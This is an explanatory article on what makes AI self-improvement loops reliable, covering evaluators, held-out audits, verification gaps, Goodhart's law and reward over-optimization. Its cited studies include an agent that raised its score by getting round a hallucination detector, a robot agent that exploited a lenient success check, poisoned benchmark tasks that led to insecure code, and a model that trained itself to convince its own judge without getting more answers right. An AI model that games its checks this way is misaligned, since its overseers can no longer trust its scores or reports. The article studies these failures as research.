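# Conditions under which recursive self-improvement of AI systems is reliable

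## How a self-improvement loop works and what makes it reliable

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's retained improvements help it produce further improvements. Today the system is usually a language model (a program trained on text to generate text) together with the code that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round of the self-improvement loop, the software proposes a change to the system, scores the changed version, and keeps or rejects it. The change may be to a prompt, a tool, a file of notes, the training data or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Because the loop keeps whatever scores higher, its scores are almost guaranteed to rise. Whether the system also gets better at the work people want from it depends on conditions that researchers have only recently begun to identify.

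Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument premise by premise and pointed out that it takes two things for granted: intelligence is something real, and one system can have more of it than another.

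The argument also needs a machine that can tell whether a new design is better than the old one, a step that Good passed over. Without this ability, the machine will produce a series of designs with no guarantee that any of them is an advance. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Around the same time, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI". According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), its self-improvement expands its capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks.

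Working systems came later, but then appeared very quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026. In the subset used to measure growth, the number of papers per quarter rose from single digits in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. The search method favours recent work, so the exact growth rate deserves little weight. Only 60 of the 1,250 papers deal mainly with theory, limits and safety. The AI laboratories already have models write much of their code, but they publish only part of their work.

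### The parts of the loop, and one round of it

A loop has four parts. The current system is the version in use. The improver proposes changes to it. The evaluator scores each candidate, and may be a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model (a model judge). The promotion rule uses the scores to decide which candidate becomes the new current system. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "improver" more broadly, for the whole mechanism, including evaluation and selection. The narrower sense is more useful for judging a loop, because a system may be able to rewrite the part that proposes changes but not the part that scores them.

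*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a self-improvement loop small enough to follow. The system is a coding agent, which is a language model inside a program that lets it open files, edit them and run commands. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the agent could change the code around the model, including its own tools. At first, it could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file.

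A round begins with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known ways of checking the result. The agent attempted 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software projects, and 50 from LiveCodeBench, which resembles competitive programming. Robeyns and colleagues added two exercises of their own, one in editing files and one in finding where a piece of code defines a given name. The evaluator then computed a utility from three measurements:

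$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{\text{cost}}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{\text{time}}{300}\right)\right)$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1, cost is in dollars per problem and time is in seconds. A run that hit the time limit had its utility halved. The version and its results were added to an archive. The promotion rule selected the best version in the archive so far as the improver. The improver looked through the archive, identified a possible improvement and wrote it into the code. The new version was then tested on the same benchmark.

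Early in the run, the agent wrote itself a "smart" editing tool that changes only the relevant lines of a file. Later versions could use that tool to edit their own code, which is a small example of the recursive part of the process. Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, the success rate on the SWE-bench problems rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 44% in round 12, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. Because the rule goes back to the best version in the archive, the next round does not have to build on a bad one.

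Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used a different promotion rule. They kept every version that ran and could still edit code, reasoning that a mediocre version may lead to a better one. They chose parents from this archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few existing offspring. Each parent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposed a feature and built it. In 80 rounds the SWE-bench score rose from 20% to 50%. The agents could not modify the selection process. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a higher benchmark score means better coding ability and therefore a better ability to self-modify.

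### True performance and the scores that stand in for it

To say when that assumption holds, one needs a name for what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, supply a definition. Let $Q$ be the whole range of tasks the system is meant for, each weighted by how often it comes up, and let $s(A,W)$ be the score, between 0 and 1, of system $A$ on a task $W$ drawn from that range. The true performance of $A$ is its expected score:

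$$V(A) = \mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\,[\,s(A,W)\,]$$

The improvement from replacing $A$ with a candidate $B$ is $V(B)-V(A)$. Promoting $B$ when this difference is zero or negative is a false promotion. Every loop has to estimate $V$, because nobody can run the system on every task it might meet.

Much depends on what goes into $Q$. In round 9 the coding agent built a tool that finds definitions by parsing the structure of the code, and its scores improved. Robeyns and colleagues suggest that the tool may have exploited the fact that their benchmarks were mostly in Python. That is an improvement for a system meant for Python programmers, but the same tool, with the same benchmark score, may add much less to the true performance of a system meant to work in a dozen languages.

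The development score, which the loop uses to choose among changes, differs from $V$ for two reasons, even in a well-designed loop. First, it is measured on a limited sample of tasks. If a system's true success rate is 45%, its score on a fresh random draw of 50 tasks will fall between about 31% and 59% 95% of the time. Second, once a loop has used a set of tasks to decide what to keep, the surviving versions are partly the ones that this set happened to favour, so their scores on it overstate their performance.

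A self-improvement loop therefore needs a sealed audit, an evaluation that the system cannot see or alter and whose tasks were not used to develop the changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, point out that the audit's grader must be independent as well as its tasks. If the model judge that guided the search also grades the hidden tasks, any systematic error in that judge will inflate both the search scores and the audit scores. They cite a robotics study in which accepted changes repeatedly passed their tests while the robot never succeeded at the target task.

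Sun and colleagues kept their data separate in experiments with a loop that improved programs for classifying types of forest cover. The loop used 50,000 examples to fit the programs, 20,000 to give the improver feedback, and a separate set of 2,000 or 10,000 to decide promotions. The researchers estimated true performance on another 50,000 examples that the loop never used. On that last set, up to 20.7% of the promotions under existing evaluation methods proved false. A loop in which the agent writes its own tests needs similar separation. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a design in which hidden tasks decide acceptance and the agent learns only "accept" or "reject". Even that signal steers the search a little, so the design holds back another set for the final evaluation.

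Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They found that 60% reported results on tasks that weren't used for selection, and 22% audited two or more reruns of the full loop. Human readers who coded a random sample got lower figures, 45% and 14%. For a large share of the reported gains, the separation between development and test is therefore partial, unstated or missing, so readers can't be sure whether the system improved or was just fitted more closely to the development tasks.

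### What a loop can change

The same census separates four kinds of change, which differ in how far a mistake can spread. A loop may correct a single answer, which leaves nothing behind when the task ends. It may change retained state, meaning the weights, prompts, memory or tools that carry over into later tasks. It may also change the improver, or change the evaluator and therefore the definition of success.

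*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences with an agent that keeps submitting untested code. A reminder to run the tests this time affects one answer. A permanent instruction to run them before every submission changes the agent's retained state. If the agent revises the rule that selects its training examples, so that it learns more from cases in which it skipped a test, it changes how later versions learn. It could go further and replace the procedure that revises such rules, for instance by searching over several candidate rules instead of adjusting a single one.

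Pu and colleagues reserve the word "recursive" for that last case, where the system revises the mechanism that produces its revisions and then uses the new version to make later ones. Many authors use the word more loosely. The distinction is also hard to draw for coding agents, because the same code does the tasks and makes the changes. Even when a system can revise its improvement mechanism, the revisions may not make that mechanism better.

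If the evaluator changes between rounds, a score of 60 today and a score of 50 last week measure different things, and the difference between them is not evidence about $V$. Chen, Wang and Qu divide the 1,250 papers in their survey mainly by whether the evaluator stays fixed. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, outside evaluator, so people can compare one round with another. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also rewrites the criteria or the improvement process, and has no fixed reference point outside the loop. Nearly all the surveyed papers study bounded self-refinement. The two coding agents above are also mostly bounded, because they rewrote their own tools but not the benchmarks people had set. Most of the evidence about reliability therefore comes from bounded loops, and applying it to a loop that sets its own standards is an extrapolation.

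### What "reliable" requires

A self-improvement loop is reliable if its gains are real and lasting and it preserves its safety constraints. These three requirements follow Pu and colleagues, who add a fourth, effective human oversight. People rely largely on that oversight to find out whether the other three are met.

A gain is real when $V(B)-V(A)$ is positive for the version that the loop promotes. These gains add up to a lasting improvement only while the intended tasks stay the same and each promoted system stays unchanged. But tasks shift, and systems keep accumulating memories and skills after promotion. Pu and colleagues cite work in which a growing stock of skills made it harder for an agent to retrieve the right one and lowered its performance. An average can also rise while one ability decays, which nobody notices until that ability is needed.

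Safety constraints are behaviours or limits that every new version must keep. Task scores do not measure them unless someone includes them in the scoring. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted benchmark tasks that led an improver to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

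Three threats recur throughout the research. Bias amplification occurs when a system learns from its own outputs or judgments and a systematic preference or error grows as a result. Overfitting to noise occurs when a loop keeps versions that were only lucky on the tasks at hand and builds on them as though they were better. Divergence between metrics occurs when the development score keeps rising while the outcome people care about stalls or falls. It can start before the first round, when somebody decides what the loop should measure.

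## Choosing an outcome that can be measured

A self-improvement loop can improve a system only if its evaluator distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. If the evaluator accepts both at the same rate, the accepted candidates are on average no better than those the improver proposed, no matter how many rounds the loop runs.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. A checker accepts 90% of the right answers, which is 270 of them. The quality of the accepted set then depends on how many of the 700 wrong answers also get through:

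| Share of wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 right, 70 wrong | 79% |
| 70% | 270 right, 490 wrong | 36% |
| 90% | 270 right, 630 wrong | 30% |

In the last row the checker has done nothing. In general, if the model is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts right answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, the share of accepted answers that are right is

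$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

and this exceeds $p$ exactly when $a$ is greater than $b$. So a fairly poor checker can still help a little. A checker that prefers wrong answers, perhaps because they sound more confident, does harm. The starting accuracy matters too. With the best checker in the table and a model that is right only 1% of the time, about 8% of the accepted answers are right, and training on them would mostly teach mistakes.

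Anyone planning a loop can estimate $a$ and $b$ by grading a few hundred outputs by hand and seeing which ones the checker accepts.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this idea a general form. Let $J(f)$ be the expected score of a model $f$ on some task. A verifier $g$, which may be the same model, rates each response, and the ratings decide which responses to keep or how much weight each one gets. The generation-verification gap is the difference this makes:

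$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f \text{ after filtering by } g) - J(f)$$

In the table above, the gap is 49 points, then 6, then 0.

A positive gap improves the model only if training teaches it to produce the better answers. If that step loses at most $\varepsilon$, the new model gains at least $\text{gap}-\varepsilon$. The model's answers must also vary, because the verifier can't select a better answer if they are all the same.

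Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models by having each model judge its own 128 responses to each question. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for all the Qwen-2 models, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. That makes sense, since recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

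A task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular checker. Checking a completed sudoku grid, for example, is much easier than completing one. On 288 small puzzles, the Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters (weights) solved 9%, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 percentage points. The version with 7 billion parameters solved 2%, and filtering added nothing.

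When the researchers repeated the process on school mathematics problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also lost variety. Given many attempts at a question, the trained versions were less likely than the originals to get it right even once. In the first round, two of the models improved by more than the gap could explain, because training had also taught them the required answer format.

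These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but one pattern is relevant to any self-improvement loop. The gap grew when a stronger model did the checking and shrank when a stronger model did the answering, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. Each successful round of improvement therefore makes the next one harder unless the evaluator improves too.

### Sharpening, and whether a closed loop adds anything new

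A model that trains on its own output without outside feedback cannot gain new information. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that such training sometimes helps anyway because a model spreads its probability over many responses, and the ones it rates most highly are often better than the ones it typically produces. Training can shift probability toward the highly rated responses, a process they call sharpening.

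In the simplest version, the model rates a response by the probability it assigns to the whole text. Models write one token at a time, and choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely response. Finding that response can be computationally intractable, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy. A model can therefore be better at rating responses than at finding the one it rates highest. A sharpening method draws $N$ responses to each question, keeps the most likely one and trains the model on it.

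This works only if the favourite turns up in the sample. Write $y^{*}(x)$ for the model's likeliest response to a question $x$, and $\pi(y^{*}(x)\mid x)$ for the probability of drawing it. The coverage coefficient is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^{*}(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

$C$ is 20 if the favourite appears once in 20 draws on every question, and a million if it appears once in a million. Huang and colleagues proved that, for any method that only draws responses and reads their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to $C$. They also showed that a method that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid this limit, if the class of models has suitable structure.

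The theory takes the model's most likely response as its target and assumes that this response is good. In experiments with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 responses often beat the usual method of choosing each token in turn. But when the model is confident in a wrong answer, sharpening makes it give that answer more often.

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) refines this account by modeling the gains as an exponential approach to a ceiling. It suggests that a limited amount of outside data may raise the ceiling by improving the verifier.

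*Phantom Gains* (2026) describes both sides of an ongoing disagreement about whether training can take a model beyond what it could already do. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem, which suggests that training had concentrated existing abilities. Yuan and colleagues argue that prolonged training does add new ones. The evidence is easy to misread because, if one success is enough to count a problem as newly solved, an unchanged model appears to have learned to solve 28% of the problems it previously failed.

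### Ranking the signals

An outside check avoids the basic limitation of a closed loop because each verdict can add information the model lacked. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far their acceptances can be trusted, from most to least trustworthy: formal verifiers, executed tests, learned judges, and the system's own confidence. Stored reference answers fit just below tests, since a matching final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound.

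| Signal | What an acceptance shows | How a bad candidate can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The formal statement differs from what people meant |
| Executed tests | The program passes these tests | The tests miss a case |
| Reference answers | The final answer matches the key | The model guessed, or the key is wrong |
| Model judge | Another model approves | The judge shares the mistake or likes the style |
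| The system's own opinion | The system is confident | The system is confidently wrong |

Tests are somewhat less reliable when the system writes them itself. More reliable measures also tend to cover fewer tasks, since very few tasks come with a proof checker, while a system can give an opinion of its own work on any task.

Chen and colleagues claim that demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking, with the largest and best-established gains at the top. They describe this as a qualitative pattern in the papers they read, so it is unclear how well it would hold under a closer test.

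### Loops with checks that a computer can run

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes one of the clearest successes, a Google DeepMind system of the same name that searches for better programs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that scores the result. In each round, the system picks earlier programs from a database and shows them, with their scores, to Google's language model Gemini, which proposes edits. The system then runs the edited program, scores it and adds it to the database. It runs quick tests first so that poor candidates fail before they use much computing time.

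One target was matrix multiplication, an operation that computers perform constantly. The schoolbook method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for matrices of complex numbers that needs 48. The evaluator rounded the entries of each proposed solution to whole or half numbers, so the method had to be exact.

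Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems that ask for an object with some extreme property, such as a dense packing of shapes. The system matched the best known result on about 75% of the problems and beat it on about 20%.

Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made an important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's edits, so this is a modest form of recursive self-improvement.

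The system needs a score that a computer can calculate, and Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. Even for suitable tasks, writing the score can be hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions. They worked out much of what they wanted only after seeing what the system did with their first attempts at a score.

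The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own tools, relies on software tests. Besides the rise on SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues reported a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. They also checked whether the improvements carried over to tasks outside the search. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The transfer was weaker in the other direction, with the Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the initial agent.

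The improved tools also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer Anthropic model than the one used in the search, the initial agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the initial agent solved 23.0% and the evolved agent solved 33.0%. At least part of the gain therefore came from the tools and was not specific to one model.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the loop to reduce hallucinated tool use, where a model writes as though it had run a tool that it never ran. An automatic detector supplied the score. The loop found ways to reduce the fault, but one version raised its score by getting round the detector. An automatic check is still reliable only to the extent that it covers what people want.

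### Models correcting themselves without help

A model that rereads its own answer and decides whether to change it ranks last. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models mostly could not correct their reasoning this way, and that asking them to try could make their answers worse. In terms of the earlier example, the models accepted right and wrong answers at rates that were too similar.

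That result describes prompted models from 2023 and does not settle what later models can do, but it changed how people build these systems. Chen and colleagues find that almost every new system in their survey bases its critique on something external, such as a program's output or a document search. They also cite work suggesting that unaided correction is still somewhat useful when a model can recheck explicit requirements, such as a word limit, and less useful when it must reconsider an open-ended argument.

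Finding the error seems to be harder than fixing it. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that revision improves when something reliably identifies what is wrong. They also describe SCoRe, a method that trains a model to correct itself over several turns instead of asking it to.

Revision without outside information tends to run out of new content. In a study that Chen and colleagues describe, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, and informational change fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round increased it again. In another study, of literary translation with nine models, revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original, which is harder to judge by rereading the translation.

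### How well the ranking predicts gains

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer a rough numerical test in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. They collected 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields and placed each field on a five-step scale according to how people check practical work in it. The steps are, in order, executed tests or exact answers, simulation, reproduction of a published result, laboratory measurement, and expert assessment where there is no objectively correct answer.

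Of the 55 loops, 53 fell on the first three steps. Fields where checking is harder have fewer loops, with a rank correlation of −0.75, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Fields where models already perform well also have more loops, so Tan and colleagues separated the two factors in the 17 fields that had suitable scores. With model ability held constant, the correlation between checking difficulty and the number of loops was still −0.67. With checking difficulty held constant, the correlation between ability and the number of loops fell to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant.

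This is good evidence that people build loops where checking takes little effort, but weaker evidence for the claim about gains, because small and large successes count equally. Researchers also choose fields with convenient benchmarks for other reasons, such as finishing a paper.

A better test would keep the model and the tasks the same and change only the training signal. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, came close to this with logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They trained Google's Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. In one condition the training signal came from the model's judgments of its own answers, and in the other it came from the true solutions.

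The 4-billion-parameter model started at 31.0%. One round with its own judgments raised its score to 40.7%, while one round with true solutions raised it to 46.6%. More elaborate use of its own judgments reached 44.8%, compared with 53.3% for the best result with true solutions. The 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% by judging itself. But the 12-billion-parameter model, which criticised and revised its answers over several turns, reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with true solutions.

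The answer key remained the better training signal, but how much better depended heavily on the model. The smallest model's own judgments were nearly useless for training, while the largest model's were almost as good as the answer key, at least on these puzzles and with more computation.

A strong signal does not guarantee a lasting gain either. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which a model trained on programming tasks with a checkable reward first improved and then collapsed, sometimes to a success rate near zero. The reward was sound, but the training process was unstable. The ranking is therefore best read as a guide to how much a model could learn from an evaluator. How much of that it does learn depends on its ability and the stability of training.

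### Work that no program can grade

Tan and colleagues found that models score between about 68% and 81% on tests of knowledge in economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy, comparable to their scores in fields where loops already work. But they found only one loop in the five fields, which sorts legal cases by criminal charge. Practical work in these fields has no automatic test.

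The missing loops may be due to models' weak practical ability as well as problems with checking. Tan and colleagues compared tests of knowledge with tests of practical work in six fields, and the practical scores were 35 to 83 points lower. Most of these comparisons combine results from different systems, so the exact gaps are uncertain. A model that can pass an exam in a subject may still produce too little good practical work for even an excellent evaluator to select from.

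In research, a loop is well suited to running an experiment and measuring its result, but judging whether the experiment is worth running is harder. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions that reviewers had scored for soundness. The twelve leading models tested on it were consistently too optimistic, and a judge with that bias accepts too many bad proposals, like the checker in the lower rows of the first table.

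Deciding which questions to ask is even harder. Even with an accurate evaluator, a loop can keep improving its answer to a question that no longer matters, and its scores won't show this. A correct result can also hide a misunderstanding. In one set of physics simulations that Chen and colleagues mention, agents reached the right answer but argued for an explanation that their own data contradicted.

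The same division applies to automated alignment research, in which AI systems work on making AI behave as people intend. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a self-improving system could work on its own safety and transparency if its evaluation included them. Their hallucination experiment was a small example. The researchers knew the fault and had a detector for it, so the loop had something to reduce. This approach can extend to other failures that people have described and can recognise. A failure that no one has described has no detector, so a loop that happened to fix it would not score any higher.

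### Whether better evaluators will widen the range

People who expect loops to spread further can reply that "uncheckable" outcomes are only those that current evaluators can't check. The soundness of a research proposal was once purely a matter of opinion, but the benchmark of 1,099 proposals has made it measurable, if imperfectly. Chen and colleagues cite methods that split an overall judgment into yes-or-no questions that people can audit, and others in which models write scoring guides that come closer to experts' own.

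Combining weak checks can also help. When Song and colleagues had a small Qwen-2 model judge its own answers, one form of questioning gave a gap of 5.3 points and another gave 2.8. Keeping only the answers that passed both gave a gap of 7.7 points, because each form caught some errors that the other missed.

Part of a field can become checkable before the rest does. Tan and colleagues point out that a single stage of the work, such as running an experiment, may have an observable result even when the overall conclusion does not. A loop around that stage can produce records that people use in the next stage.

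So far, self-improvement loops have spread mostly to more tasks whose outcomes are easy to measure. Tan and colleagues added 33 loops to their collection in August 2026, and all of them used tests, exact answers or simulation. This does not show that harder cases are out of reach, because the period is short and builders naturally take the easy cases first.

The disagreement is about whether evaluators can improve faster than the mistakes they have to catch become subtle. A system can train its own evaluator, but that evaluator also has to be checked, and Chen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether this solves the problem or only shifts it to the evaluator. The obvious safeguard is comparison with human judgments, but this is slow in fields where even experts learn only years later who was right.

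The acceptance rates can also get worse during a run. Song and colleagues held tournaments in which a model compared pairs of answers, then compared the winners with each other. Each further round generally helped less, because the remaining wrong answers were increasingly ones the model was bad at rejecting. If a checker does well on a hand-graded sample before the first round, that is evidence only that it can catch the mistakes in that sample, and later rounds will produce others.

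## Keeping the score tied to the goal

An evaluator's blind spots matter more with each round of selection. A self-improvement loop keeps the candidates that score highest, and a candidate can score high because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. Selection favours both kinds, so the surviving versions are usually worse than their scores suggest.

Suppose that a candidate's score $S$ is its true quality $V$ plus an independent error $Z$ that averages zero, and that both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a candidate with score $s$:

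$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[V] + (s-\mathbb{E}[V])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and the evaluator's error have equal variance, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. If the error has three times the variance of the quality, the candidate is on average 2.5 points better. The fraction of the score advantage that reflects quality shrinks when candidates become more alike in quality while the evaluator's errors stay as large, as can naturally happen late in a run.

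In this simple model, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so harder selection helps less than expected but does no harm. It can do harm if very large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum with errors from a power-law distribution, which produces far more extreme values than a normal one. When the errors have a heavier tail than the quality, the correlation between score and quality turns negative among the top candidates. An extremely high score then mostly reflects an extremely large error, and searching harder makes the result worse.

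### Four ways a score comes apart from its goal

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. People now usually shorten Goodhart's law to "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that this phrase covers.

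Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the formula above, where selecting for an imperfect score also selects for its errors. It affects every inexact measure. Part of the error comes from chance in which test tasks were chosen, and a larger sample of tasks reduces that part.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection favors candidates for which the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge might read too low at speeds above those it was designed for. A similar problem can arise when a model judge has learned from ordinary answers and a self-improvement loop starts to produce answers unlike any of them.

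In causal Goodhart, the attempt to raise the measure breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. A coding agent does the same if it writes a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.

In adversarial Goodhart, a second party responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly invented) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. The robot mentioned earlier, which repeatedly passed its tests but never completed its task in 123 rounds, is a similar case. According to Chen and colleagues, who examined 90 self-improvement studies, its evaluator counted a reach as successful if the arm came within a sphere around the target. The agent learned to stop exactly on its surface.

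These mechanisms often occur together, but they need different remedies. Adding test tasks will not help if the judge has a systematic preference, because the same preference will affect the scores on the new tasks.

### Reward over-optimization

Gao and colleagues measured how far a system can optimize a learned score before the true outcome gets worse. They worked with reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human preferences to measure the effect would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the preferences it predicted. They then optimized a language model's answers against the small reward models and checked the results with the large one, whose rating they called the gold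 score.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers to a question and keeps the one that the small model rates highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. In both cases the researchers measured how far the optimized model had moved from its starting behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the change in gold score followed these curves:

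$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the reward model. At small distances the $\alpha$ term dominates and the answers really improve. At larger distances the $\beta$ term brings the gold score down. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score under best-of-$n$ peaks at about 1,400 answers per question and then falls, although the small model's rating keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

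Larger reward models and more preference data raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though this may depend on the training settings. Larger language models gained less from the optimization than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

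These experiments used GPT-3 models and an artificial standard of truth, so the shape of the curve is their lasting result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far the model should be allowed to move, given the number of human comparisons the score is based on.

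The development score keeps rising after the true outcome has peaked and started to fall, so someone running a loop cannot detect the decline from that score alone. They need a second measurement to see it.

### A development score that stopped predicting the result

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at Amazon that had such a second measurement. The loop improved the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which is the training that follows initial training on text. The target was a public competition in logical reasoning puzzles, with about 4,000 entries. In each of four rounds, eight agents edited the training code and data, ran the training and tested the results. One of the eight only repeated the baseline, to show how much scores varied by chance. A separate agent then summarised the eight sets of results and the competition's leaderboard,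 and another used that summary to rewrite the search instructions for the next round.

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The development and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In round 3 the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's most obvious weakness, and raised its score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The development score rose by 0.09, but the leaderboard score changed by only 0.01. When the agents then gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the score on those puzzles fell and the leaderboard score did not, so equation puzzles were evidently not what limited the model in the competition. The instructions for round 4 were to seek changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard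 score, and the final result was 0.01 below the best human entry.

Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery by the loop, which revised what it counted as evidence. But people had already stated, in instructions the agents could not edit, that the leaderboard was authoritative and that its distance from the development score was a signal to watch. The case is therefore good evidence that a loop can act on a divergence once people have told it which measure to trust, but weaker evidence that a loop would notice the divergence by itself. The leaderboard also guided the search, so it was no longer a sealed audit. The last gain of 0.01 comes from a single campaign in which chance variation was already a problem by round 2.

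### Training a model to convince its own judge

The Amazon loop could compare its development score with an outside result. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) examines what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts without outside correction.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then graded them itself without an answer key, which is a form of self-play. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected answers to the same questions less likely. Zhou checked the final answers to 1,319 separate test problems against the true solutions, which neither the model nor the judge saw.

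Across three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while the share of correct answers went from 0.209 to 0.202. A team that looked only at the judge's pass rate would have thought the model now solved 94% of the problems instead of 20%.

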